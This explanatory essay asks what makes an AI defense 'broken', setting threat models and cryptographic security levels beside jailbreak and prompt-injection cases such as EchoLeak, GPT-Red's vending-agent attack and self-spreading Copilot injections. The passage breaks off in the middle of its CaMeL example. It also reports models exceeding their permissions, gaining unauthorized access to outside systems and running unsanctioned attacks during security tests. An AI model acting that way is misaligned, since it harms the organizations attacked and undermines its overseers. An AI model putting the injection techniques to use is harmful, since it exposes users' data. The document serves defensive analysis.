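# What it means for an AI defense to count as broken

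## What a defense claims and what would refute it

An AI defense is a measure meant to prevent or limit some harm from an AI system. Developers train chatbots to refuse dangerous requests, screen their inputs and outputs, monitor what they do, and restrict what they can access. Testers and attackers look for ways around these measures, and often call a defense broken when they find one. Some mean only that a way around it exists. Others mean that attacks work often, or with few resources, or that harm would probably go unnoticed. A result that settles whether a defense is broken in one of these senses can be nearly irrelevant to another.

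The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has produced the standard example. In December 2025 AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* set two findings side by side: the Institute's testers had got past the safeguards (defenses against misuse by users) of every system they tried, and the expert time this took had gone from 10 minutes to over 7 hours between two leading models released six months apart. The British government, in its announcement *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, conceded the first finding and wrote of "huge strides". The news site UKTN, in *AI safeguards improving but still vulnerable, report finds* (2025), led with the flaws. The pattern has continued since, with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 falling after six hours according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. (Every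 system the Institute tried is not every system on the market. Anthropic reportedly kept its Mythos 5.1 from the Institute before release, as Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, wrote.)

Is a defense that falls after seven hours of expert work broken? That depends on what somebody said it would do.

### Jailbreaks, injections, filters and monitors

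A harmless example can illustrate the main terms. The owner of an imaginary bookshop puts a chatbot on the shop's website and configures it never to reveal a novel's ending.

A *jailbreak* is an input with which a user gets a model to do what its developer trained or set it to refuse. For example, a customer might ask the chatbot to play a gossip who has just finished the book. If the chatbot then reveals who the murderer was, the customer has jailbroken it. A *prompt injection* is a set of instructions, hidden in material a model reads, that makes the model act against its user's interests. Suppose a customer asks for a summary of a cookbook's reviews, and one reviewer has hidden a line telling any AI reader to recommend a rival cookbook. If the chatbot follows that line, the customer gets bad advice without knowing why.

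*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes jailbreaks, in which a user subverts the intent of the model's designer, from prompt injections, in which an outsider subverts the intent of the user. Jailbreaks mostly produce content that is dangerous to the public, whereas injections typically harm particular people, for instance by leaking their private data, deleting their files or sending emails in their name.

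A *filter* inspects a model's inputs or outputs and blocks whatever it recognizes as forbidden. The bookshop's filter might compare each reply with a list of endings and hold back any match. A *monitor* watches and raises an alarm. A second model could read the shop's conversations and alert the owner whenever the chatbot puts a book in somebody's basket unasked. In practice, the two terms overlap. The monitors described in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), by the research nonprofit FAR.AI, include programs that read a model's reasoning before the model answers, and such a program can block a reply as well as report it.

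Developers rarely rely on one of these alone. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes refusals trained into the model, classifiers (trained programs that sort the forbidden from the permitted) around it, and offline detection afterwards. This is *defense in depth*, the use of several imperfect layers, none of which the developer promises will hold alone. It makes "broken" ambiguous, because a tester can defeat one layer and still get nothing past the whole defense.

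### Who attacks, and what they know

A *threat model* is a description of who the attacker is, what they want, what they know and what resources they have. Without one, the claim that a defense works has no definite meaning.

Access is the entry that varies most. Nasr and colleagues distinguish three levels. A white-box attacker has the model's parameters (the learned numbers that make it up), can watch its internal states, and can calculate how a change in the input would alter the output. An attacker with less access can only send inputs and see the scores the model gives to its possible outputs. The most restricted attacker sees only the finished text, like a customer of the bookshop. A filter that is useful against that customer can be worthless against someone who has downloaded the model because, as AISI points out, anyone who runs an open-weight model (one with published parameters)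 can switch off the extra monitoring.

Evaluations also differ in how much computing power and effort they allow the attacker. Nasr and colleagues give their attackers ample computing power because they want to know whether a defense works, not how hard it is to beat. FAR.AI bases its headline figures on a low-effort attacker with an automated toolkit. A defense could fail the first test and pass the second without either team having made a mistake.

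Security's rule about what attackers know dates from 1883, when the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a cipher should stay safe even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. In its general form, *Kerckhoffs's principle* is that a defender should assume the attacker knows the design. Designs leak, and replacing a leaked design is slow and expensive, while replacing a key is easy. The principle applies to AI a little awkwardly, because a chatbot trained to refuse has no key. Its developer can keep the parameters and the exact filter settings secret, but attackers who send thousands of messages learn something about both. Nasr and colleagues attribute the assumption that attackers have ample computing power to the same tradition, but Kerckhoffs's principle covers only knowledge, and computing power is a separate entry in the threat model.

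An attacker who knows how a defense works can use that knowledge against it. An *adaptive attack* is designed or tuned to beat the particular defense being tested. The alternative is a *static test set*, a fixed list of old attacks. Testers can use it to learn whether those attacks still work, but they learn very little about what new attacks a determined attacker might devise.

Adaptive attacks can succeed far more often than static ones. Nasr and colleagues examined two defenses against prompt injection: Spotlighting, which puts special marks around trusted text, and Prompt Sandwiching, which repeats the user's request after the untrusted material to keep the model on task. Static attacks from a standard collection of simulated assistant tasks succeeded as little as 1% of the time. When the team ran an automated search against each defense, the success rate rose above 95% for both. These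 defenses were made of instructions and formatting, and newer models with heavier protection do better, up to a point. *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026) covered 7,826 harmful requests. Both models resisted most attacks, and static disguises failed almost completely. Most of the attacks that succeeded were adaptive.

It isn't always obvious which kind of test produced a public score. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) does label one set of its jailbreak tests as static. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces a safety index that depends partly on whether refusals hold under "common adversarial techniques". That is useful for comparing models, but it's a narrower question than whether a model would withstand an attacker who had studied it specifically.

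### Three groups of researchers

Much of the disagreement over "broken" comes from people who were trained to protect different things.

Security practitioners, who protect systems and data, would ask whether a line like the one in the poisoned cookbook review could be used to get the customers' addresses or place an order. Where possible, they want a *security boundary*, a separation in the system that its developers promise it will enforce. Any crossing of that boundary counts as a flaw, even if nobody has exploited it.

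Machine-learning robustness researchers protect a model's behavior on hostile inputs. Their field developed around adversarial examples, which are inputs (often images) altered to make a model misclassify them. Nasr and colleagues recount that variants of simple, well-known attacks regularly broke defenses published at leading conferences. Because of this history, these researchers tend to discount any defense that nobody has attacked adaptively.

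*AI control* is research on keeping AI systems safe even if they try to cause harm. The attacker in the threat model is the AI itself, which is already inside the system, holds legitimate permissions and may have read about the monitors in its training data. It is limited mostly by how many attempts it can make, since each one risks exposure.

Events in 2026 made this threat model seem more plausible. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* describes Claude models that reached the internet during security tests and gained unauthorized access to three organizations' systems. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that OpenAI's model engaged in unsanctioned attacks more often than two of its predecessors, in a fully simulated setting and with its cyber classifiers turned off. The prompts in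 such cases had asked the models only to complete a cybersecurity exercise. This behavior falls short of a model setting out to do harm. But no outsider had jailbroken the models, so a defense designed to detect only malicious users would not have been checking for this behavior.

### Four forms of claim

Most claims that developers, vendors and researchers make about defenses fit one of four forms. Each form depends on a threat model, which defines the attacks that count, and a *judge*, the person, rule or model used to decide whether an attack succeeded.

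| Claim | Exact negation | What refutes it |
|---|---|---|
| No attack works | Some attack works | One bypass |
| Attacks succeed at most *x* of the time | Attacks succeed more than *x* of the time | Enough attempts to show a share above *x* |
| Success costs at least *y* | Some attack succeeds for less than *y* | One success whose full cost was below *y* |
| Harmful acts are caught with probability at least *z* | Harmful acts are caught with probability below *z* | Enough harmful acts, with enough of them missed, to show a share below *z* |

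A *bypass* is one instance in which an attacker gets what the defense was meant to prevent. Suppose the bookshop's owner hires a tester, who makes 1,000 attempts over six hours and gets the chatbot to reveal one ending. The monitor alerts the owner within a minute. If the owner had claimed that no customer could ever extract an ending, this bypass refutes the claim, however well the defense performs later. It would not refute a claim that at most 1% of attempts would work, since only 0.1% did, or a claim that extracting an ending takes at least five hours of work. It is also consistent with a claim that the monitor catches at least 95% of leaks, though one caught leak is little evidence for that claim.

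Different results would refute those three claims. If 30 of 1,000 attempts had worked, that would be far too many for chance to explain at a true rate of 1%. If the monitor had missed 20 of 100 leaks, the 95% claim would not hold. The cost claim covers every attack, so a bypass refutes it only if it costs less than the claimed minimum, and a single schoolchild who gets an ending in ten minutes would be enough.

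If a developer promises perfection by setting *x* at zero or *z* at one, a single failure refutes the claim. A single failure can also be enough on a short test. One successful attack from a fixed list of 20 is 5%, which refutes "at most 1% of this list". A cost claim needs to specify whether *y* is the minimum any attacker could pay or the amount an attacker should expect to pay, because a lucky guess refutes only a claim about the minimum.

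Refuting a defense's claim can also show less than it seems to. To refute the claim that attacks succeed at most 1% of the time, it's enough to show that they succeed 2% of the time, which doesn't mean that they usually work. Calling the defense "broken" on this basis may be right about the claim but still mislead most people about how well the defense works.

Real claims fit these forms fairly well, though not exactly. OpenAI states a rate when it reports that Astra refuses 91.5% of the requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, against 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. One working jailbreak on social media would not contradict that. FAR.AI makes a claim about cost when it reports that, for the two strongest models it tested, an attacker with its toolkit would probably need more than $14,000 to find a jailbreak that works on most of the harmful requests in a domain. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues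 that the company would probably mitigate catastrophic harm from certain kinds of misbehavior by its own models, partly through monitoring. This is close to a detection claim, but it uses "likely" instead of a number for *z*, and it is hard to say what observation would refute it.

AISI's two findings now look less contradictory. The claim "no attack works" is false of every system the Institute tested. The claim "a successful attack takes at least an hour of expert time" is false of the model that testers broke in 10 minutes. The test of the other model, which took seven hours to break, neither refuted nor established that claim. A successful attack sets an upper limit on the time needed but doesn't show the minimum, so a cleverer tester might have broken the second model in under an hour.

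Neither security practitioners nor robustness researchers keep to one form of claim. Security practitioners insist on boundaries, but they also trust ciphers that an attacker with unlimited computing power could break, because no real attacker has it. Robustness researchers report success rates, yet Nasr and colleagues hold that a defense which fails against any one adaptive attack of the kind they describe "cannot be considered robust". By "attack" they mean a method, and the methods in their experiments mostly succeeded more than 90% of the time, so an attacker must do more than find a single bypass to meet their standard.

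Institutions also mix the approaches. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* puts protection against misuse and protection against misaligned models together under defense in depth. AISI has staff who jailbreak safeguards and a Control Red Team that stress-tests the monitors AI companies use internally. In November 2026 it warned that the choice of attack policy, roughly the rule a simulated attacker uses to decide how and when to attack, can make tests of a monitor misleading. Robustness researchers have made much the same complaint about static test sets for years.

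## How cryptography defines a break

Cryptographers have the most exact definition of a break. The designers of a cipher (a method of scrambling messages with a secret key) state how much work an attacker would need to defeat it. Any attack that needs less work is a break, even if nobody could carry it out. In a well-known example from the cryptographer Bruce Schneier, trying every key takes 2^128 encryptions, so an attack that takes 2^110 is a break. At a billion billion encryptions per second, that attack would still take about 40 million years.

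This is the one of the four forms of claim that concerns the resources an attack needs. Cryptographers can make it exact because they also define a successful attack exactly.

### Advantage and concrete security

The definition takes the form of a guessing game. An attacker gets a box that contains either the real cipher, with a random key, or an ideal one, which assigns a different random output to every possible input. The attacker can feed messages into the box and study what comes out, and then has to guess which cipher is inside. The attacker's *advantage* is the gap between two probabilities:

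advantage = | P(guesses "real" when the cipher is real) − P(guesses "real" when the cipher is ideal) |

Someone who flips a coin or always guesses "real" has an advantage of zero. The game is designed to favor the attacker. Anyone who could work out the key could also win the game, so a cipher that is secure in the game is also safe from that worse attack.

DES, the standard American cipher of the late 1970s, has 2^56 possible keys. An attacker has the box encrypt a block of zeroes, then tries every DES key to see whether any gives the same result. If the box contains DES, one of them will. If it contains the ideal cipher, the output could be any of 2^64 values, and the DES keys produce at most 2^56 of those, so the chance of a false match is at most 1 in 256. The attacker's advantage is therefore at least 0.996, close to the maximum of 1. But this attack isn't a break, because the attacker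 has to try all the keys.

A useful definition therefore has to limit the attacker's resources as well as the advantage. In *concrete security*, a scheme is (t, ε)-secure if no attacker with resources t gains an advantage above ε. Here t is usually a number of computing steps, with separate limits on memory and on how many messages the attacker can have encrypted. An attacker who can try only 2^40 DES keys has about a 1 in 65,000 chance of finding the right one.

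Cryptographers usually summarize a scheme's strength as a *security level in bits*. A scheme has n bits of security if the best attack takes about 2^n steps, so each extra bit doubles the work. An attack that takes fewer steps doesn't lower the level if its chance of success falls in proportion. For example, trying 2^100 of a cipher's 2^128 keys succeeds with probability 2^-28, which is consistent with 128 bits of security.

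### AES lost two bits and stayed in use

The Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) adopted in 2001, protects much of the world's web traffic and stored data. Its smallest version, AES-128, has a claimed security level of 128 bits. The best publicly known attack on the full cipher, published in 2011, takes about 2^126.1 steps.

That makes the attack almost four times faster than trying every key. On the imaginary machine above, it would take about 3 trillion years instead of 11 trillion. It would also require the victim to encrypt 2^88 blocks chosen by the attacker under a single key. By the strict definition, AES-128 has been broken since 2011, but nobody had a reason to stop using it. This is a *theoretical break*, which shows that a cipher falls short of its stated security level but requires more resources than any attacker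 has. A *practical break* is one that somebody can carry out.

Cryptographers also attack weakened versions of a cipher to see how much margin the full one has. AES-128 scrambles its input in 10 rounds. Anthropic's *discovering cryptographic weaknesses* describes how its model Claude Mythos Preview found an attack 200 to 800 times faster than the previous best on a 7-round version. The attack is still far from practical, and it doesn't work on the full cipher. Aumasson (2026), in *LLMs won't break symmetric crypto*, thought the model's failure to find anything stronger against the most closely studied cipher was perhaps more significant than the attack it found.

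The same model did more damage to HAWK, a candidate for a new digital signature standard. It reduced the work needed to attack the smallest version from 2^64 steps to 2^38, which makes the attack practical. HAWK-512, a larger version, was meant to have 128 bits of security and now has at most 108. Nobody can carry out an attack of that size, but Aumasson called it a "meaningful break". HAWK's designers could restore the original security level by doubling the size of the keys, but Anthropic points out that the scheme would then lose much of its appeal. How serious a theoretical break is therefore depends on how much security is left and what the scheme would have to give up to restore the rest.

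### SHA-1 took twelve years to fail in practice

SHA-1 is a hash function, a program that turns a file of any length into a short fingerprint, in this case 160 bits long. Software long used these fingerprints to check that a document or a website's certificate was genuine. This works only if nobody can find a *collision*, meaning two different files with the same fingerprint. Hashing random files should produce a collision after about 2^80 tries, so SHA-1 had 80 bits of security against collisions.

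In 2005 Xiaoyun Wang, Yiqun Lisa Yin and Hongbo Yu announced an attack that could find a SHA-1 collision in about 2^69 steps, some 2,000 times fewer than the 2^80 needed by brute force. They had not produced an actual collision, and their result did not immediately let anyone forge anything new. NIST still responded in 2006 by telling US agencies to stop using SHA-1 for digital signatures as soon as practical, and to use its successors after 2010. The migration was slow, and browsers kept accepting SHA-1 certificates for years.

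In February 2017 researchers at Google and CWI, a Dutch research institute, published a SHA-1 collision: two different PDF files with the same SHA-1 fingerprint. Finding it took about 2^63 SHA-1 computations. Someone soon added the two files to the code repository of WebKit, the engine behind Apple's browser, and the repository stopped working properly. The developers of Git, the most widely used system for tracking changes to code, added a check for such collisions. The major browsers were already dropping SHA-1 certificates because of plans that dated back to the theoretical break.

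The best argument for counting theoretical attacks as breaks, which can otherwise look pedantic, is that they may give users years to move before an attack becomes practical. Attacks tend to improve, and computers get cheaper. But a theoretical break doesn't always lead to a practical one. Fifteen years after the theoretical attack on AES-128, nobody has published a practical one.

### The findings of late 2026

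Two recent announcements test the definition from opposite sides. On November 30, 2026, Anthropic released a quantum algorithm for some of the mathematical problems behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA, the NIST standards meant to withstand quantum computers. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a panel of 21 cryptographers, explains that the improvement is *asymptotic*. If the schemes grew in a certain way, the number of operations the attack needs would rise much more slowly than anyone had thought. At the sizes people use, however, the attack would need far more than 2^1000 operations, vastly more than the older attacks.

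Concrete security concerns only the sizes people use, so the quantum attack on the math behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA isn't a break. Cryptographers have an "infamously low bar" for calling a standard broken (Martin, 2026, *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*), and the attack doesn't meet it. NIST (2026) remains confident in the standards, but *Claude AI Finds Quantum Attack on ML-KEM and ML-DSA Math* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that Anthropic is now less confident that this family of schemes will hold up in the long run.

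The other announcement came with no published attack. Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) disclosed that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, but they didn't name the schemes. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, had already inferred from the US government's advice that 256-bit elliptic curves, which secure many connections, are probably broken or much weaker than people thought. Nobody has confirmed this, but the two companies are moving their own systems to newer schemes by mid-2027, several years ahead of plan. They note that the weaknesses "have always existed". A published security level is an estimate of how much computation the best possible attack would need, and for these schemes the estimate was apparently wrong from the start.

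### One curve and four standards

The idea behind (t, ε)-security can be drawn as a curve, with the attacker's effort along the bottom and the probability of success up the side. For each budget, the curve shows how likely the best attack within that budget is to succeed. It never falls, because an attacker with more resources can always do what one with fewer could. To call a scheme (t, ε)-secure is to say that at budget t the curve is no higher than ε. (Strictly, the height is the advantage, which leaves out whatever an attacker could get by blind guessing.)

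The different standards for calling an AI defense broken are different ways of reading this curve. Suppose that each attempt to get an ending out of the bookshop's chatbot has a 0.1% chance of working, whatever happened before. The curve then looks like this:

| Attempts | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 100 | 9.5% |
| 693 | 50% |
| 1,000 | 63% |

People who count any bypass as a break check only whether the curve ever rises above zero, and here it does on the first attempt. An attack success rate is the curve's height at a chosen number of attempts, so a tester could truthfully report 0.1% or 63%, depending on how many attempts each attack gets. Attacker effort is the number of attempts needed to reach a chosen chance of success, which here is about 693 for an even chance. Three testers could give these three answers and still agree about how the chatbot behaves.

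Cryptographers can't use the first of these standards, because the chance of success is above zero from the first guess against any cipher whose key an attacker could guess and check. A random guess at an AES-128 key, for example, has a 2^-128 chance of being right.

Detection changes the shape of the curve, because it adds a chance that someone cuts the attempt short. Suppose that each failed attempt has a 1% chance of alerting the bookshop's owner, who then bans the customer for good. If p is the chance that an attempt works and d is the chance that a failed one leads to a ban, a customer with unlimited patience eventually succeeds with probability

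p / (p + (1 − p) × d)

which is about 9% here. Without the monitor, it would approach 100%. The monitor helps much less if a banned customer can simply open another account. Ciphers usually get no such help, because an attacker who has copied an encrypted message can work on it at home, where nobody is watching. Someone who has downloaded an open-weight model is in the same comfortable position.

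### Whether the definition works for AI

In his 2022 talk *A crisis in adversarial machine learning*, Nicholas Carlini said that cryptographers took less than six years to get to AES, which he called "basically perfect". Researchers working on hostile inputs to neural networks had already spent longer than that, he said, and were still publishing defenses that undergraduates could break, though they had learned how to test a defense properly. The talk predates today's chatbots, and safeguards have improved a good deal since. But AISI's testers needed seven hours for the stronger of their two models, which is still far less than 3 trillion years.

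One reason for the gap is that adding one bit to a cipher's key doubles the work of trying every key but adds almost no work for the user. Nobody has found a comparable way to strengthen a chatbot. Cipher designers also try to remove every pattern that would let an attacker describe the computation more simply, which is why Aumasson expects ciphers like AES to remain unbroken. Neural networks are also hard to describe simply, but a white-box attacker can still calculate which changes to an input will help.

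AI defenses also fail with less warning. Cryptographers can show on paper that an attack would work but would take more resources than anyone has. Checking such a result is slow. According to Anthropic, two researchers spent nearly a month gaining confidence in the attack on 7-round AES, which the model had found in a week. AI testers usually discover a bypass by carrying it out, so it is already practical when they find it.

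The most basic obstacle to applying the cryptographic definition is that most developers of AI defenses publish no security level. FAR.AI's $14,000 figure is a tester's estimate, and no developer has promised it as a minimum against all attackers. Without a promised minimum to compare an attack against, the definition can't be used to decide whether a defense is broken.

A developer could, however, claim that an attacker who sees only the model's replies and has 40 hours of expert time has at most a 5% chance of finding a jailbreak that works on most forbidden requests. This would essentially be (t, ε)-security, with the attacker's effort measured in hours or dollars instead of encryptions. Testers could refute the claim, but the developer couldn't prove it, just as nobody has proved that AES is secure. Anthropic and OpenAI write that "systems earn trust by surviving repeated attempts to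 break them". AES has had 25 years of such attempts, whereas developers often replace a model within months.

The form of the definition carries over, but choosing the number is harder. The 128 bits of AES-128 come from the length of its key, and decades of work on similar ciphers give cryptographers some reason to expect that no attack will be much faster than trying every key. A developer's figure of 40 hours would come from what the last group of testers managed, and a slightly better group might well refute it. A more cautious developer could claim only ten minutes, which would be far harder to refute but of very little use to anyone. DES ended up in roughly that position. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, built a machine for less than $250,000 that found a DES key in under three days by trying one key after another. This did not refute the security claim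 for DES, which was only that breaking it would require a search through 2^56 keys.

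## When any bypass counts as a break

The strictest standard takes no account of effort: a defense is broken once anybody has got past it. Cryptographers can't use this standard, but many of the people who secure websites and operating systems do, and some of them apply it to AI. If a developer has claimed that no attack works, the standard needs no further justification. Most developers claim less than that. To hold them to it anyway, a critic needs an argument, and the usual one has three premises:

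1. *Unlimited search*: attackers can keep trying for as long as they like.
2. *Full harm*: one success does all the harm that the defense exists to prevent.
3. *Reuse*: once somebody has found a bypass, others can use it again.

The conclusion is that a defense with any bypass at all has failed.

If attackers can search without limit and a single success does the full harm, any bypass counts as a break, because they will eventually find any bypass that has some chance of turning up. Reuse matters mostly when one of those two premises is doubtful. A bypass that does only a little harm each time may do a lot when repeated a million times. And even if most attackers would give up after an hour, one patient person could find the bypass and post it online for the others.

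### Where the premises hold

Unlimited search is realistic for open-weight models, because nobody can ban an attacker who has downloaded one. It is less realistic for hosted models, though attackers can sometimes practice elsewhere. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes a model trained to attack other models. One of its targets was an AI agent (a system that takes actions by itself) that ran a vending machine at OpenAI's office. GPT-Red refined its attacks on a simulated copy of the agent and then used them on the real one. The agent cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, ordered a new item worth over $100 to sell for 50 cents, and canceled another customer's order. Anyone monitoring only the real agent would have missed the practice runs. However, OpenAI had given GPT-Red a description of the system and a close simulation, and an outside attacker might have neither.

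Whether a single bypass does the full harm depends on what the attacker is after. A leaked password can't be made secret again, and a customer of the imaginary bookshop who learns who the murderer was can't unlearn it. But the loss from refunds can be limited. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) compares an agent to a customer service worker who can hand out refunds and gift cards. The employer expects customers to fool the worker now and then, so it limits the amounts, and a successful trick costs one refund. For jailbreaks, the harm also depends on how much a single bypass unlocks, because one forbidden answer may be a small part of what somebody needs to build a weapon.

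Attackers can reuse a bypass most reliably when nobody can change the defense. A developer can't recall an open-weight model, so a bypass for it keeps working permanently. Hosted models do change, which can make an old attack much less effective without stopping it completely. OpenAI reports that one class of attack succeeded over 95% of the time on GPT-5.1 but less than 10% of the time on the later GPT-5.6 Sol.

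A few attacks spread by themselves. Simon Willison (2026), the programmer who coined the term "prompt injection", reports Håkon Måløy's discovery that instructions hidden in a Word document can make Microsoft's Copilot copy them into the next document it helps write, and from there into others. After 144 days to work on a fix, Microsoft still had none that covered the whole class of attack.

The argument is therefore strong against refusal training in an open-weight model that contains dangerous knowledge, but weak against a closely monitored AI shop assistant that can refund at most $20.

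### What Microsoft promises about Windows

Windows contains dozens of protections, and researchers keep finding ways around them. Microsoft's servicing criteria for Windows, which date from 2018, set out which of these bypasses the company will fix with a security update. Microsoft intends to issue an update or guidance if a reported flaw violates the goal or intent of a security boundary or a security feature and is severe enough. Otherwise, the flaw normally has to wait for a later version of Windows, if Microsoft fixes it at all.

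Microsoft draws its security boundaries between code and data that have different levels of trust. A classic one runs between ordinary programs and the kernel, which is the core of the operating system. Microsoft makes similarly firm promises about some features, such as disk encryption. It lists other protections as defense in depth, because they have limitations by design:

| Windows protection | What it is for | Does Microsoft intend to fix bypasses with security updates? |
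|---|---|---|
| Kernel boundary | Keeps programs without administrator rights out of the kernel | Yes |
| Virtual machine boundary | Keeps one virtual computer out of another | Yes |
| BitLocker | Keeps encrypted data unreadable while the device is off | Yes |
| Address space layout randomization | Makes it hard to predict where things are in memory | No |
| User Account Control | Prevents unwanted system-wide changes without an administrator's consent | No |

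Microsoft reasons that a bypass of a defense-in-depth feature poses no direct risk by itself. An attacker who has defeated memory randomization, for example, still needs a flaw that affects a security boundary, or some way of tricking a person. So Microsoft counts any bypass as a break only for the protections it has made firm promises about.

Letting the vendor decide which defenses are security boundaries gives it a lot of power. Many people probably think the User Account Control prompt, which asks for permission before a program changes the system, is a security boundary. Microsoft has decided it isn't and pays no bounty for bypasses. But Microsoft's list of boundaries is public, so researchers can check in advance which bypasses will count.

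This scheme puts refusal training and filters in the same category as memory randomization. But Microsoft can tolerate bypasses of memory randomization only because there is a boundary behind it. If an AI agent can read strangers' messages and send out its owner's files, there may be no other protection behind the filter, in which case a bypass of the "extra" layer does the full harm.

### Prompt injection and SQL injection

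SQL is the language that many websites use to query their databases. In an SQL injection, an attacker types a fragment of SQL into a form, and a vulnerable website passes it to the database, which runs it as a command. Parameterized queries prevent this by sending the command and the visitor's text separately, so the database never treats the text as a command, whatever it contains. These attacks peaked around 2010 and are now rare on websites, according to *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC).

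Prompt injection resembles this problem, since the reviewer who hid a line among the cookbook's reviews got a model to treat data as an instruction. David C, a technical director at the NCSC, thinks the comparison is dangerous because it leads experienced engineers to expect the same kind of fix. A language model has no separate channel for instructions. It predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) from all the text so far, wherever that text came from. Developers can train a model to favor its user's instructions, or mark the untrusted text, but David C thinks they are trying to impose a distinction between data and instructions on a technology that doesn't make one.

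David C calls such a model an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program with special privileges that someone with fewer privileges tricks into misusing on their behalf. Engineers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but for a language model, David C advises them to use ordinary code to limit what the model can do, and to log failed actions, since attackers usually have to refine an attack before it works. If a system can't tolerate the remaining risk, it may not be a good use for a language model.

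David C says there's "a good chance" that nobody will ever properly mitigate prompt injection the way parameterized queries dealt with SQL injection. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, goes further and calls prevention impossible in the general case. A commenter objected that the paper behind Schneier's claim was about jailbreaks, and that other architectures might keep trusted and untrusted text apart. The objection seems fair. Today's models lack that boundary, but it would take a proof to show that every future model must lack it too.

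Willison draws the harshest conclusion from the comparison, that a defense which stops 99% of attacks is not good enough. People often tell him that such a defense is worth having because no security fix is perfect. In *100 percent*, he replies that parameterized queries are a perfect fix for SQL injection. If he makes a mistake in applying them and somebody reports it, he can correct it and be back at 100%. If they stopped only 99% of attacks, nothing people do with SQL databases would be safe. Some products claim to catch 95% of prompt injections, and in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* he calls that "very much a failing grade" in web application security.

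The arithmetic supports him, given the premises. If a product stops 99% of the attacks on some list, an attacker can look for one of the remaining 1% and use it every time. If it has a 99% chance of stopping each attempt, an attacker who makes 100 independent attempts will probably get through. But the attacker must be able to make those attempts, or learn from someone who did. Web applications are also a demanding standard for comparison. Banks, by contrast, accept fraud filters that miss some fraud, because they can often reverse a bad payment or absorb the loss.

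### EchoLeak

In 2025, Aim Security showed that an email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant with access to an organization's mail and documents, leak data to the email's sender without the recipient clicking on anything. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), Copilot retrieved data from outside the malicious email and put it into a request that the attacker could observe. The subtitle of *EchoLeak* (2025), a paper on the case, calls it the first real-world "zero-click" prompt injection exploit in a production system.

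Microsoft entered the flaw in the public catalog of software vulnerabilities as CVE-2025-32711 and rated its severity 9.3 out of 10 (critical). The US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5 (high). Microsoft fixed the service and said it knew of no attacks on customers.

Under the any-bypass standard applied here, one demonstration by researchers was enough to count as a vulnerability, with no victims and no measured success rate. The severity scale has no entry for a success rate, and its closest equivalent is a choice between low and high "attack complexity". The two scores show that people can agree that something is a vulnerability and still disagree about how bad it is.

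EchoLeak was a vulnerability because an outsider could get at an organization's data. Getting the model to follow an outsider's instructions would not have been enough. Microsoft (2025), in *How Microsoft defends against indirect prompt injection attacks*, counts an injection as a vulnerability only if it has a security impact on the user. Microsoft's severity classification for AI systems rates an injection as critical if it lets an attacker take another user's data without a click, and as important if a click is needed. If the attacker can only influence what the model writes, Microsoft treats it as a content issue and assesses it separately. Microsoft's *Copilot Bounty Program* normally pays nothing for injections that affect only the attacker, or for getting Copilot to reveal its hidden instructions.

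So Microsoft has moved the boundary from the model to the system around it. It assumes that some injections will succeed and tries to keep them from doing harm. Where possible, it uses what it calls deterministic defenses, which guarantee that a particular attack will fail whatever the model does. For example, after the researcher Johann Rehberger reported that an injection could leak data through an image's web address, Microsoft blocked that route in ordinary code. Under these rules, the poisoned cookbook review would probably count only as a content issue, even though the customer still ends up with the wrong cookbook.

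### Whether developers expect a complete fix

In December 2025, OpenAI wrote in *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* that prompt injection, like scams, is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". In March 2026, it recommended designs that limit the damage when an attack succeeds. For instance, if ChatGPT is about to send a third party something it learned in a conversation, a separate check either blocks the transfer or shows it to the user for approval. In July, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol fell for only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections, although OpenAI had used GPT-Red's attacks to train the model.

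Anthropic has grown more confident. When it released Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025, it warned that a 1% attack success rate was still a "meaningful risk" and that no browser agent was immune. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that Opus 5, released in July 2026, withstood every attack in 129 browser scenarios. In August Anthropic published a test of Claude Code, its coding agent, in "auto mode", which vets the agent's actions so that the user needn't approve each one. None of 720 injection attempts succeeded. An Anthropic employee had already said that the company had "pretty much mitigated every attack". Willison wrote that he would love to believe it but wanted more independent confirmation.

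Less than three weeks later, Rehberger announced an attack on Opus 5 in auto mode that he said worked 80% of the time and ended with the agent running malicious code. A reader then pointed out that the model had never followed any hidden instructions, and Willison agreed that this wasn't a classic prompt injection. Whether it was a bypass depends on the claim. The attack contradicts the claim that an attacker can't get Claude Code to run malicious code, though not the claim that Claude Code ignores injected instructions. The first claim is closer to what most users would want to know about.

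### CaMeL enforces its rules outside the model

CaMeL, a design that Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025 as *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, invites the any-bypass test because it comes with a guarantee. Suppose the bookshop's owner tells an assistant to send a distributor the price list mentioned in the distributor's last email. In an ordinary agent, one model reads both the request and the email, so a line hidden in the email could change what happens next. CaMeL divides the work:

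1. One model sees only the owner's request and writes a short program: find the email, extract the name of the file and the address, fetch the file, send it. This model never reads the email, so the email can't add or change any steps.
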